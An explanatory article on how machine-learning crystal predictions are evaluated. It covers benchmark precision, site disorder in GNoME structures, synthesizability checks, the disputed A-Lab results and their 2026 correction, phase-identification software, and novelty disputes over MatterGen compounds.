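*A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) introduces Matbench Discovery, a public benchmark that measures precision under realistic conditions. Each network predicts which of about 215,000 candidate structures, made by swapping elements in known crystals, lie below the Materials Project's hull. DFT calculations place about 33,000 of them there, so a random pick would be correct about 15% of the time.

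The networks have improved quickly. On the current leaderboard of Matbench Discovery, the highest precision is 94%, for a model added on 31 October 2026. But 15% is a generous share of stable candidates. Merchant and colleagues put the hit rate of earlier searches from formulas alone at 1%. Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* gives each model's error rates, from which the precision at 1% follows by the arithmetic above:

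| Model | Added | Precision in the benchmark (15% stable) | Precision if 1% were stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3GNet | September 2022 | 44% | 4% |
| MACE-MP-0 | July 2023 | 58% | 7% |
| Network trained on GNoME's data | February 2024 | 84% | 23% |
| eSEN-30M-OAM | March 2025 | 93% | 42% |
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM | October 2026 | 94% | about 48% |

The last model's error rates were calculated from its published precision and combined score. The right-hand column uses the same error rates for the harder search, but a model's actual rates there could be lower if most of the extra candidates were very unstable and easy to reject, or higher if their chemistry was unfamiliar.

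A small average error doesn't guarantee few false positives, because many candidates lie close to the hull. A network with an average error of 17 meV per atom, the leaderboard's best, can easily misclassify a structure 10 meV above the hull as stable. Riebesell and colleagues report that one version of a network called CGCNN had a lower average error than the original (113 meV against 138) but also lower precision (39% against 44%), because more of its predictions clustered near zero.

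One way to reduce false positives is to consider only the candidates with the largest predicted margin of stability. EquiformerV2, one of the best networks in the 2025 study, had a precision of 77% overall but about 97% among the 10,000 structures it ranked most stable. Another way is to run DFT on the candidates that pass the network's screening, as DeepMind did. Its networks' false positives used computer time but did not enter the final list. False positives are more worrying in searches that rely on a learned model for the whole stability test.

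Databases can disagree about whether a candidate is stable, so it also helps to check more than one. Di Gianluca and colleagues tabulate the stability of their 34 targets according to three databases. OQMD and the Materials Project list Ti₂Pt₈Ge as stable, by 4 and 45 meV per atom, but Alexandria puts it 103 meV above the hull. When the team melted the elements together, the predicted structure did not form.

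But the benchmark takes its correct answers from DFT. A precision of 94% means that 94% of the structures a network classifies as stable are also stable according to DFT. If a crystal is ordered in the DFT calculation but would be disordered in reality, a network with a perfect score would reproduce the error.

### Whether the elements would mix

To check for disorder, researchers compare how much ordering lowers a crystal's energy with the entropy it would gain by mixing, multiplied by the temperature. This entropy term is *kT* ln 2 per shared site, the same as for sodium and potassium chloride. Two metals that share *N* sites equally have about 2ᴺ possible arrangements, so Boltzmann's formula gives an entropy of *k* ln 2ᴺ, or *k* ln 2 per site. At 1,200 K, an ordinary temperature for making oxides, the term is about 72 meV per site.

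The double perovskite A₂BB′O₆ has ten atoms in its formula, and only B and B′ mix, on two sites. The gain from mixing is therefore

2 × 72 meV ÷ 10 atoms ≈ 14 meV per atom.

The ordering energy is the energy needed to scramble B and B′ at absolute zero. If it is 5 meV per atom, the disordered crystal is more stable at 1,200 K by about 9 meV per atom. If it is 30 meV per atom, the crystal should stay ordered. The ordering energy tends to be high when B and B′ differ greatly in charge or size, and some double perovskites are ordered, so partial swaps were reasonable to try. But the program can just as easily swap half the terbium in a crystal for samarium, which is so similar in charge and size that the ordering energy is probably low.

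The compound's distance from the hull measures only its stability against separating into other compounds, so it is the wrong number to compare with the 14 meV. A double perovskite could lie 50 meV per atom below every competing mixture and still have an ordering energy of 1 meV. It would not decompose, but its B and B′ atoms would mix. Di Gianluca and colleagues found such a case in Sc₂Pd₅Au. The three databases list it as stable by 10 to 35 meV per atom, yet in the sample the palladium and gold shared sites.

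The calculation is rough because it compares perfect order with complete randomness. In real crystals, certain atoms often end up next to each other more than chance would predict, which reduces the entropy of mixing. A sample might also become ordered during slow cooling, if its atoms can still move. When the ordering energy is near 14 meV per atom, the answer is uncertain and a proper simulation is worth the computing time.

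Many of GNoME's structures are far from that borderline. Song, Law and Cheng (2026), in *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis*, found that in 92% of the known crystals they used, no more than two thirds of the sites in the repeating cell are distinct under the crystal's symmetry. Of 5,000 GNoME structures sampled at random, 41% exceeded that limit. They examined 150 of these and found that 113 contained a pair of nearly interchangeable elements, such as zirconium and hafnium or two rare earths. When they treated each pair as one element, 78% of the 113 fell within the limit.

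They then used DFT to calculate the energy of every distinct ordering of 23 such structures and of 10 experimental crystals. Scrambling the elements raised the energy by a median of 0.1 meV per atom in the GNoME structures and 36 meV in the experimental ones. A double perovskite with an ordering energy of 0.1 meV per atom would become disordered at about 8 K. Song and colleagues chose the 23 structures because they already looked suspicious, so the 0.1 meV median doesn't describe the whole database. For those 23, though, the calculations largely settle the dispute in the chemists' favour, and they use the same method that DeepMind used to predict the structures.

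### Predicting disorder from a formula

Calculating every ordering is too slow for hundreds of thousands of compounds. Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, trained a neural network to predict from the formula alone whether elements will share sites. They used 118,684 experimental structures from the ICSD, all measured at room temperature and normal pressure. Elements shared sites in 35% of them. On structures held back from training, the network was right 90% of the time, compared with 65% for always answering "ordered".

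The network labels 80% to 84% of the compounds in GNoME's database as probably disordered, depending on the certainty threshold. For Materials Project compounds with no match in the ICSD, the range is 39% to 47%. Jakob and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. The first is that GNoME has more compounds of four or more elements, and disorder is more common among known crystals with more elements. Merchant and colleagues had presented their gains among compounds with more than four elements as a strength. The second reason is that DeepMind excluded formulas already in the other databases, which consist largely of ordered crystals, and this may have pushed the search toward combinations that tend to be disordered.

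Jakob and colleagues warn that the estimate is quite uncertain, because GNoME's formulas are unlike the ones the network learned from. How wrong would it have to be to change the conclusion? Let *p* be the true share of disordered compounds and *f* the share of ordered compounds that the network wrongly flags. Even if it catches every disordered compound, the flagged share is *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Setting this to 0.80 gives

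*p* = (0.80 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f*),

and any disordered compounds it misses would make *p* larger. On familiar compounds *f* is just under 5%, which gives 79%. If the network wrongly flagged half of GNoME's ordered compounds, *p* would still be 60%. A majority of the database is therefore probably disordered unless the network fails very badly on it. That would still leave tens of thousands of ordered structures.

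Outside its training data, the network flags nine of Cheetham and Seshadri's ten random entries, missing only an actinium compound, and 16 of 23 A-Lab products for which Leeman and colleagues identified known disordered forms. So it may miss a fair number of disordered compounds unlike those it was trained on.

The best test so far comes from Di Gianluca and colleagues in Florida, who list the network's estimated probability of disorder beside the outcome for each of their targets. The estimate was above 50% for nine of the ten targets that formed disordered versions of the predicted structure, and 20% or less for all six that formed a predicted ordered structure. The team had picked some targets because the network predicted they would be ordered, so the sample is not random, but the separation is still impressive.

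When a compound gets a high score, it is better to rewrite the prediction with shared sites before anyone makes it than to delete the compound. Otherwise, a disordered product could later count as a success for the ordered prediction. Jakob and colleagues note that calculations on the ordered version can give some idea of the disordered material's properties, and a disordered compound might also be new.

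### Whether a laboratory could make it

A low disorder score doesn't mean a compound will form. Eleven of the Florida targets came out as mixtures of other phases, and nine of those eleven had scored 20% or less. The remaining check is whether some recipe would produce the compound instead of competing phases.

Several groups have trained networks to predict this "synthesizability" directly. Chemists rarely publish their failures, so the networks learn from known compounds and a large pool of unlabelled ones, some of which nobody has tried to make. Their developers usually report recall, the share of known compounds that a network accepts, which is about 80% to 90%. Recall doesn't measure how well a network rejects compounds that can't be made, and a network that accepted everything would have a recall of 100%.

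Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction*, looked for a yardstick that doesn't need failures. They collected 2,495 published reactions that had produced oxides of two metals and gave each a selectivity score:

Γ = *w*₀Δ*G* + *w*₁*C*₁ + *w*₂*C*₂.

Here Δ*G* is the free energy of the reaction that forms the target, *C*₁ measures how strongly the starting powders tend to form something else, *C*₂ measures how readily the finished target reacts with leftover powder, and the *w*s are weights. A low Γ is better. Γ can differ widely between materials at similar heights above the hull. In the collection, the oxides LaNb₃O₉ and LaGaO₃ lie 31 and 33 meV per atom above it, but LaNb₃O₉ has a Γ of 102 meV per atom and LaGaO₃ only 40, because the powders for LaNb₃O₉ have a much stronger tendency to form LaNbO₄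 instead.

Γ was below 100 meV per atom for 92% of the successful reactions. Most known crystals also lie within 100 meV of the hull, so the team treated a compound beyond either limit as unlikely to be made. They then generated 2,673 new oxides with an AI model. About 60% were too far above the hull, and about 60% of the remaining 1,057 had no sufficiently selective recipe, which left roughly 420, or 16% of the original set. Schlesinger and colleagues compared four published synthesizability networks with these limits and found that the networks generally accept too many candidates, though some gave lower scores to less stable compounds.

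This is good evidence for giving a high synthesizability score little weight, but it doesn't prove that the rejected oxides can't be made. LaNb₃O₉ is just outside the limit on Γ, and chemists have made it. The limits also concern reactions between solid powders, whereas the networks are meant to predict whether any method would work. The energies of the new oxides came from CHGNet, a learned model whose average error on Matbench Discovery is 63 meV per atom, which is large compared with a limit of 100. The overall tendency probably holds despite these problems, but the result for any single oxide may be wrong.

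Another approach is to compare a predicted crystal with those chemists have already made. Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, sorted 167,500 ICSD entries into groups of similar structures. About 61% of the crystals published after 2010 fell within a group formed from earlier ones, compared with 36% of a public sample of 5,000 GNoME structures. Hypothetical structures in the Materials Project, most of which predate the current AI models, scored almost the same as GNoME's, and those from Alexandria scored lower. So computed proposals in general are further from known chemistry than new experimental discoveries are.

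None of the 5,000 GNoME formulas appears among ICSD compounds reported since 1980, largely because DeepMind accepted only formulas missing from the existing databases. Their absence is therefore weak evidence that the crystals can't be made. The difference in structure is weak evidence too. About 39% of the real crystals discovered after 2010 fell outside the existing groups, compared with 64% of the GNoME sample. If most of that sample can't be made, falling outside the groups has a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.6 (39% / 64%), which would lower a crystal's chance of being makeable from 50% to about 38%.

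Nguyen and colleagues suggest trying familiar formulas with familiar structures first if the aim is to synthesize as many predicted crystals as possible. A search for something new calls for nearly the opposite approach. Cheetham and Seshadri's conditions conflict in the same way, because proposals closer to known compounds are more credible but less novel. A laboratory that attempts proposals further from known compounds should expect more failures. Those failures would be worth publishing, since the synthesizability networks have almost no failed attempts to train on.

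## Identifying what a robot laboratory has made

Calculations can estimate how likely a compound is to form, but once a laboratory has heated the powders, somebody still has to work out what it made. The A-Lab is the best-documented case, because the Berkeley team published its diffraction patterns and other chemists reinterpreted them.

### How the A-Lab arrived at 41 compounds

The team began with Materials Project entries that met its 10 meV stability threshold and were marked "theoretical", meaning that the ICSD has no matching crystal. It dropped compounds of one or two elements, anything radioactive, toxic or very rare, and types that are hard to handle, such as sulfides. It also removed compositions that appeared in a handbook of inorganic substances or in recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 papers. Of the 432 candidates left, the team expected 146 to survive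 heating in air and chose its targets from these based on which starting powders were easy to get.

The recipe software imitates a chemist who looks up a similar compound. For MgNi(PO₃)₄, it first proposed the most common sources of each element: magnesium oxide, nickel oxide and an ammonium phosphate. It then searched 28,598 known materials for the most similar one, found BaMg₂(PO₄)₂, and adapted its recipe by replacing the barium compound with nickel oxide. Averaging the temperatures suggested for five such recipes gave 900 °C.

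After the robots had mixed, heated and ground the powders, software analyzed their X-ray patterns. For each target, the team trained a separate neural network on simulated patterns of the target and of ICSD crystals containing the same elements. The team had no measured pattern for any target, so it simulated one from the DFT structure. DFT makes crystals about 4% too large, which shifts the peaks, so the team first corrected the size with another set of networks. The software then combined the predictions of 100 versions of the identifying network for each pattern.

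A second program carried out the Rietveld refinement. It had learned by trial and error which parameters to adjust, and was rewarded for reducing the mismatch between the calculated and measured patterns. Szymanski and colleagues trained it on eight patterns, all from a single compound, Li₂MnO₃, and tested it on three mixtures of two known powders. This was little preparation for analyzing targets with up to six elements. The reward also did not lead the program to check whether a different set of phases would fit better.

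When a recipe failed, the planning algorithm used the result to choose the next one. The first four recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉ gave glassy products at 1,100 °C. At 800 °C the same powders formed Ca₃(PO₄)₂ and FePO₄, and turning these into the target would release only 8 meV per atom, too little to drive the reaction well. The algorithm searched for starting powders that might avoid forming this pair. One combination instead formed CaFe₃P₃O₁₃, which releases 77 meV per atom when it reacts with calcium oxide to make the target. At 1,000 °C this route gave a product that was 75% CaFe₂P₂O₉.

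Over the 17 days, the laboratory tried 355 recipes, and Szymanski and colleagues reported that 130 of them produced 41 of the 58 targets. Recipes modelled on the literature accounted for 35 of the 41. Two more targets formed after people reground one product and heated the ingredients of the other to a higher temperature, which brought the total to 43. To the team's knowledge, nobody had previously reported making 52 of the 58 targets.

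### The critics' four errors

Leeman and colleagues went through all 43 products. In seven, the target made up less than half of the sample by weight. They tabulated the errors in the other 36:

| Error | Number of the 36 syntheses affected |
|---|---|
| The fit is so poor that it proves nothing, often because it misses strong peaks | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
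| Nothing shows that the elements are ordered, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The identification is right, but the compound was already in the ICSD | 3 |

Many syntheses had more than one error, and only CaFe₂P₂O₉ had none.

The A-Lab's identification of Ba₂ZrSnO₆ had three problems. The fit left several clear peaks in the X-ray pattern unexplained. The Materials Project had predicted a double perovskite with zirconium and tin on separate sites, but the structure file used for the fit had them sharing a site, so the team tested a different crystal from the predicted one. Zirconium and tin also scatter X-rays similarly, which makes the extra peaks that would reveal ordering small, so the data contained no evidence of order.

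Leeman and colleagues then fitted the same pattern with four known phases. Two were leftover starting powders, SnO₂ and ZrO₂. The others were BaSnO₃, at 44% of the weight, and BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃, at 21%. Together, the four phases accounted for every obvious peak. The reaction had apparently stopped partway, and the only product containing both zirconium and tin was a disordered perovskite that chemists had reported in the 1990s.

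The critics concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds, based on the 24 syntheses without evidence of order. They can't be certain because in many of these cases the X-ray pattern can't show whether the compound is ordered or disordered. For example, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ should have tin and antimony on separate sites, but chemists described a disordered version, related to the pigment Naples yellow, in 1986. The calculated patterns of the two versions are almost identical. Leeman and colleagues fitted the A-Lab's pattern with the known compound and some SnO₂. This doesn't prove that the metals were mixed in that sample, but they argue that nothing in the data favours the new compound over the old one.

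Leeman and colleagues accepted that the A-Lab had probably made three compounds as predicted: CaFe₂P₂O₉, MnAgO₂ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂. Other researchers had reported all three by the time the A-Lab paper appeared, so Leeman and colleagues concluded that none of the lab's products was new. This is a little unfair in the case of CaFe₂P₂O₉, because mineralogists described it as a natural mineral, crocobelonite, in 2023, after the Berkeley team had submitted its paper. The prediction of the compound and the algorithm's route for making it were therefore successes.

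The critique also has limits. Its authors digitized the measurements from the published plots, lacked the instrument settings, and refined only some of the patterns in detail, listing likely matches for most of the rest. They say that others could improve on their fits. These limits make the alternative identifications less certain, especially for complicated phosphates with dozens of overlapping peaks. The limits hardly affect the finding that evidence of order was missing, since it was up to the Berkeley team to supply that evidence.

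### Eliminating the known phases

Leeman and colleagues trace many of these errors to looking only for confirmation. The A-Lab checked whether the target could explain the pattern. They argue that anyone who claims a new material must also try to explain the pattern with every known phase that could realistically have formed. If a chemist heats elements X, Y and Z to make XYZ, the candidates include XY, XZ, YZ, other combinations such as XY₂Z₄, unreacted starting powders and contaminants. A new compound is a reasonable conclusion only if it explains the data better than these do.

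The odds formula leads to the same rule. If a mixture of known phases would produce the measured pattern about as well as a new compound would, the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the posterior odds are about equal to the prior odds. The prior odds favor the known phases, since somebody has already shown that they form.

The rule will hide new compounds that diffract like known ones until somebody makes another measurement. In the meantime, the right entry in the notebook is "undetermined". This delays recognition of a real discovery somewhat, but it keeps a false one out of the databases used to train the next model.

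Elimination also depends on judgement, which is a more serious difficulty. A fit with four known phases has more adjustable numbers than a fit with one new phase, and with enough phases a chemist can imitate almost any pattern. Leeman and colleagues recommend keeping the number of parameters low. Their four-phase fit for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ is convincing mainly because two of the phases were starting materials and the other two are expected products of the reaction. A fit with four unrelated minerals would be much less persuasive. The list of known phases may also be incomplete, so failing to find a match doesn't prove that a compound is new.

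### Ceder's reply and the 2026 correction

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London who co-wrote the critique, first raised these objections on social media soon after publication. Ceder, the A-Lab's leader, answered on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he supplied further data and argued that it confirmed the laboratory had made the compounds. He said he had "no doubt" that a person could refine the patterns better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve rather than what the best human can do.

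That is a fair defence of an engineering demonstration, but it doesn't support the claim of 41 novel compounds. That claim is about the powders, so it needs the same evidence whoever analysed them. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* describes some of the new evidence as showing that the products contained the right ingredients, but a mixture of unreacted powders would contain them too.

Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that the approach deserved high-level publication. She also pointed out that many patterns from supposedly different products were identical, as they would be if one element had replaced another within the same structure.

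The formal correction came in January 2026, according to *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026). By then reviewers had assessed the work, and Szymanski and colleagues had reanalysed the X-ray diffraction patterns by hand. They upheld 36 of 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive, because diffraction alone could not distinguish the target from other known phases. They removed one further compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which had been in the training data by mistake and so was not "new" even in the correction's weaker sense of new to the platform. Leeman and colleagues had identified it as a disordered compound that chemists described in 1970.

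For the reanalysis, Szymanski and colleagues largely adopted the critics' rule. They checked whether any known phase other than the target could explain the peaks, compared the fits, and reported that in all 36 cases only a refinement that included the target was satisfactory. However, the corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partially disordered version of the target. The known disordered compound, which was the critics' main alternative, could therefore count as the target rather than as a different phase.

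### How "36 made" and "none new" can both be true

The number 36 appears on both sides by coincidence. The critics took the 43 claimed products and removed the seven in which the target was under half of the sample. Their 36 include the two that people finished by hand. The correction's 36 are the original 41 minus Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ and the four inconclusive cases. They exclude the two finished by hand and include some samples in which the target was under half.

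The two groups also count different things:

| What counts as a success | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The product contains the target, ordered or partially disordered | 36 of 57 | Szymanski and colleagues, as corrected |
| The product has the predicted structure | 3 of 58 | Leeman and colleagues |
| The product has the predicted structure, and nobody had reported it | 0 of 58 | Leeman and colleagues |

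Ba₂ZrSnO₆ shows how much the definitions can differ. If the critics' fit is correct, 21% of the powder was BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃, a known compound that has the same composition as the target, with the formula halved, but is disordered. That can count as a success under the Berkeley definition, but under the critics' definition the laboratory tried to make an ordered crystal and failed.

The Berkeley team counted disordered products as successes because the Materials Project lists only ordered structures, so an ordered entry has to represent whichever version forms. That is reasonable for testing recipes but not enough to confirm a prediction, because order affects a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic behaviour, and a disordered version may lack the predicted properties. Some disagreements are also about whether the compound formed at all. For the perovskites KBaGdWO₆ and KBaPrWO₆, Leeman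 and colleagues considered the published fits too poor to show that either the ordered or the disordered version was present.

Even as a test of recipes, the result is less impressive than the headline rate suggests. The corrected supplement by Szymanski and colleagues lists earlier reports of the same or a closely related composition for 44 of the 57 targets, though the A-Lab's recipe software had not seen those reports. Counting the inconclusive ones and the two finished by hand, the A-Lab's reported products include 38 of those 44 targets but only 4 of the 13 for which the team found no earlier report.

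The four samples most likely to contain a new compound are KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆, Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄ and CaNi(PO₃)₄. Leeman and colleagues judged the fits for the first three too poor to prove anything, and found that the calculated diffraction pattern of CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost identical to that of the known Ni₂(PO₃)₄. Better measurements of these four powders would have been more informative than refining the original eight-minute scans again.

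### Checks that would settle most cases

A chemist should begin with competing models: the predicted crystal, its disordered version, and the known phases that might have formed. Software measures how well each model fits the data using *R*wp, the weighted difference between the calculated and measured diffraction patterns. A low *R*wp is not enough to confirm the predicted crystal, because a missing ordering peak may rule it out while barely changing *R*wp. It is better to look directly at the peaks where the models differ.

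The target Mg₃MnNi₃O₈ should have a diffraction peak near 18.4°. Its height should be 59% of the strongest peak's if magnesium and nickel are ordered, but 33% if they are mixed. The A-Lab's ordered model greatly overestimated this peak's height. In Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂, ordering nickel and antimony should produce a very strong peak at 17.9°, which the measured pattern lacks.

The parameters of the fit must also be physically possible. No atomic site can be more than fully occupied, and atoms can't overlap. The A-Lab's refinement program could stretch or shrink the edges of a crystal's repeating cell by up to 10% before resetting them. If all three edges grew by 10%, the cell's volume would increase by about a third. With that much freedom, a model's peaks can shift to match those of a different compound.

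Within sensible limits, the cell size is useful evidence about composition. The cell edge is 4.214 Å in magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å in nickel oxide, and in a solid solution it changes almost in proportion to the nickel content, a regularity called Vegard's law. The A-Lab's Mg₃NiO₄ had an edge of 4.203 Å, so the nickel share is about

(4.214 − 4.203) ÷ (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26,

close to the one quarter in the formula. This supports the intended composition, but gives no support to the intended order.

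Diffraction can't measure composition directly, so chemists need a separate method. One is energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy, in which an electron beam makes each element in a sample emit X-rays of characteristic energies. The Berkeley team used it on the product of a failed attempt to make CaCr₂P₂O₉ and found 0.37 phosphorus atoms per metal atom instead of the expected ratio of about 0.66. The attempt had failed because part of the phosphate ingredient evaporated in the furnace.

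Leeman and colleagues fitted the diffraction pattern of K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃ with a known titanium phosphate and separate chromium oxide. The average composition of the powder would be the same whether the chromium was inside the phosphate or in a separate oxide. Measuring the composition of individual grains under an electron microscope could distinguish these two cases.

For the same reason, chemists usually try to make a nearly pure sample before they claim a new compound. Leeman and colleagues call the A-Lab's purity threshold of just over 50% anomalous for the field. Regrinding and reheating a sample often makes it purer, and for Mg₃NiO₄ it gave a pure phase. That phase was still disordered, which shows that purity can't replace the other measurements, though it makes them easier to interpret.

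### When X-rays cannot reveal the order

Chemists can estimate in advance whether ordering would be visible. Take a crystal with equal numbers of A and B atoms, with A at the corners of a cube and B at its centre. At some angles the waves scattered by A and B arrive in step and add up, which gives the main peaks. At others they arrive exactly out of step and partly cancel. An atom's scattering strength is roughly proportional to its number of electrons, *Z*, and a peak's intensity is the square of the combined wave. The intensity of an ordering peak relative to a main peak is therefore about

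((*Z*A − *Z*B) ÷ (*Z*A + *Z*B))².

If A and B mix at random, both sites scatter equally on average and the ordering peaks vanish.

Iron has 26 electrons and cobalt 27, so their ordering peak is (1 ÷ 53)², or about 0.04%, as strong as the main peak. Molybdenum has 42 and iridium 77, which gives (35 ÷ 119)², or about 9%. Suppose the main peak contains 10,000 counts and the background under the ordering peak contains 100, which would fluctuate by about 10 by chance. The molybdenum–iridium ordering peak would have nearly 900 counts and be obvious, while the iron–cobalt peak would have about four and be too weak to distinguish from the noise. Raising it to three times the noise would require scanning for about 70 times as long, or more than nine hours instead of eight minutes.

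Crystals can also be partly ordered. If three quarters of the atoms are on their proper sites, the average difference between the sites falls by half and the peak's intensity falls to a quarter. The molybdenum–iridium peak would then be about 2% as intense as a main peak. A missing peak therefore rules out full order more easily than partial order.

Neutrons often help because they scatter from atomic nuclei, and the nuclei of neighbouring elements can scatter them very differently. The standard scattering lengths are 9.45 femtometres for iron and 2.49 for cobalt. With these in place of *Z*, the ordering peak is about 34%, almost a thousand times the X-ray figure. Neutron diffraction requires a reactor or an accelerator and a fairly large sample, but the A-Lab makes several grams at a time. Leeman and colleagues cite a neutron study of phosphates related to the A-Lab's targets, which found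 that nickel slightly preferred the smaller of two metal sites, a preference that would have been hard to detect with X-rays.

Neutrons don't solve every case. For tin and antimony, the same formula gives about 0.01% with X-rays and only 0.3% with neutrons. For Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, it might be better to use synchrotron X-rays tuned close to an energy that one of the metals absorbs, which changes how strongly that metal scatters them.

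Electron diffraction is useful for mixed samples because a microscope can select a single grain a fraction of a micrometre across. But electrons often scatter more than once inside a grain, which can create spots where the crystal should produce none, so a faint spot that suggests atomic ordering needs careful checking.

If a chemist can grow a larger crystal, single-crystal X-ray diffraction is usually the best choice for a new structure. It records reflections separately, whereas many of them overlap in a powder pattern. A chemist used this method on K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃ in 2002 and found titanium and chromium sharing sites. The method still has trouble distinguishing elements with similar numbers of electrons, so it helps most when overlapping peaks are the problem.

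### Software that reports several answers

Few laboratories could do all this by hand for hundreds of samples a month. Ceder's group has since built software that automates the search for alternatives, described in *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025). Given a pattern and a list of elements, the program collects the known crystals that contain those elements. It tries each phase alone, then adds others to the promising ones, one at a time, up to a total of five. It removes poor candidates with a quick comparison of peaks, tests the rest with a Rietveld refinement, and reports every combination that fits about equally well.

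The quick comparison penalizes a candidate five times more heavily for predicting a peak that is missing from the pattern than for failing to explain a measured peak. This is sensible because an unexplained peak may come from another phase in the powder, while a missing peak is direct evidence against the candidate. The refinement allows the crystal's dimensions to change by at most 1%, compared with the A-Lab's 10%.

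Fei and colleagues compared Dara with Jade, a widely used commercial program, on 20 mixtures of known powders. With eight-minute scans, Dara identified every phase in all 20 mixtures and Jade did so in 18. With two-minute scans, Dara did so in 18 and Jade in 16. The gap was much wider on 20 products of real reactions in the A-Lab. Dara accounted for all the peaks in 15 of those patterns, a human expert in 16 and Jade in 7.

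The reaction test is more relevant but provides weaker evidence. Nobody knew for certain what those 20 products contained, so the score measures whether an answer explained the peaks, not whether it was right. The human expert also had Dara's suggestions to work from. Even so, a program that nearly matches an expert in a couple of minutes is a large improvement on the software behind the 2023 claims.

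One of the paper's samples shows why a list of answers is better than a single one. It contained lithium, sodium, aluminium, silicon, cobalt and oxygen, and Dara found four explanations with *R*wp between 2.20% and 2.33%. All four had the same two main phases, but the third phase could be silicon dioxide, a cobalt oxide or silicate, an aluminium–cobalt oxide or a sodium–cobalt oxide, each with a strong peak near 36.5°. A program that returned only the explanation with the lowest *R*wp would have chosen one of these based on a meaningless difference.

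Dara can only find phases that are in its database. It fails on disordered oxides of lithium, manganese and titanium, which battery researchers have studied extensively, because the ICSD has no reference structure for them. It sometimes proposes metallic lithium or sodium in powders that have been sitting in air, where neither metal would last. Fei and colleagues don't intend it for working out which atoms occupy which sites. If a predicted ordered crystal and a known disordered one have nearly the same pattern, the program can group them as equally good matches and suggest a composition measurement. If the two have the same composition, that measurement can't distinguish them, and someone has to decide whether the compound is worth a neutron experiment.

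## Deciding whether the material or finding is new

A chemist can identify a powder correctly and still not know whether anyone has made it before. Disputes about whether a material is new are often confused because "new" can refer to four different claims, and evidence for one may be useless for another.

### Four claims and the search each requires

| Claim | What to search | What the search can miss |
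|---|---|---|
| The model had never seen it | The training data | Everything chemists know that the training data lack |
| It is absent from a database | A named database, using software that matches structures | Compounds without an entry, and matches the software fails to recognize |
| Nobody has reported it | Papers, patents, theses and handbooks, under every way of writing the formula | Obscure or unpublished work |
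| It differs in kind from anything reported | Its closest known relatives, including disordered ones | Relatives that nobody has described correctly |

Absence from the training data is useful for testing a model. According to the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the MatterGen paper, the model generated up to 2,500 ordered and 8,250 disordered crystals that were in the ICSD but not in its training data. These crystals were new only to MatterGen, because chemists had already reported them. The A-Lab's "new to the platform" is a similar claim.

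In its first draft, Microsoft called a structure novel if it was missing from a reference set combining the Materials Project, Alexandria and the ICSD. A referee replied that this definition was "certainly not enough" and cited Leeman and colleagues' critique of the A-Lab. Microsoft then added 117,700 disordered ICSD structures to the reference set. It also wrote a program to check whether a proposed crystal was just one ordered arrangement of a known disordered one.

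That was an improvement, but a better matching program can't find a compound that isn't in the database. Cr₂MoO₆, one of the four proposals Microsoft tried to make, passed the new check, but another referee pointed out that chemists had synthesized it at high pressure in 1978. Microsoft replied that the ICSD didn't include that structure. The 1978 paper's French title gives only a general formula for a group of oxides, so a title search for "Cr₂MoO₆" would have missed it too.

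### How TaCr₂O₆ turned out to have a known structure

Microsoft asked MatterGen for materials with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals (GPa). One proposal was TaCr₂O₆, with tantalum and chromium on separate sites. The team made a powder from chromium metal and tantalum oxide and found that the two metals shared sites. It reported this disordered version as Ta₁/₃Cr₂/₃O₂, which is the same composition with the formula divided by three. Microsoft told the referees that the material was novel.

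Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, compared Microsoft's compound with Ta₁/₂Cr₁/₂O₂, which chemists first reported in 1971 and whose structure another group solved a year later. Both have the structure of rutile, a titanium oxide mineral. Their repeating cells have square bases and are almost the same size. The cell of Microsoft's compound is 4.640 Å wide and 3.036 Å high, and that of the older compound is 4.638 Å wide and 3.018 Å high.

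The two published structures look different because they use different axes. A crystal structure file usually lists one oxygen position, and the crystal's symmetry generates the others. Microsoft listed (0.197, 0.197, 0.5), in fractions of the cell's edges. After a 90° turn, the oxygen listed in the older structure is at (0.295, 0.705, 0), and symmetry generates another at (0.205, 0.205, 0.5). This second position differs from Microsoft's by 0.008 in each of two coordinates, which is less than the uncertainty of the measurement.

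The disordered 1971 compound was in MatterGen's reference set, and the training data contained three ordered versions of it. Juelsholt inferred from the published structures that the axes prevented a match, but did not test Microsoft's program. The difference in composition could also be responsible, because TaCr₂O₆ has two chromium atoms for each tantalum atom and the older compound has one. A program that required matching structures to have the same proportions of each element would treat the two compounds as different whatever the axes.

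Juelsholt also refitted Microsoft's X-ray pattern and got a different composition:

| | Microsoft's fit | Juelsholt's fit |
|---|---|---|
| Composition of the main phase | Ta₁/₃Cr₂/₃O₂ | Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂ |
| Chromium oxide impurity, by weight | 2% | 10% |
| Thermal motion of the atoms | Zero | Adjusted to fit the data |
| χ² (1 is ideal) | 3.596 | 1.508 |

Microsoft's model had motionless atoms, which is physically impossible. Vibration weakens the diffraction peaks, especially at high angles, so without it the calculated high-angle peaks are too strong. The fit can compensate by replacing some of the tantalum, which has 73 electrons, with chromium, which has 24. Microsoft's composition has an average of about 40 electrons per metal site, compared with about 45 in Juelsholt's.

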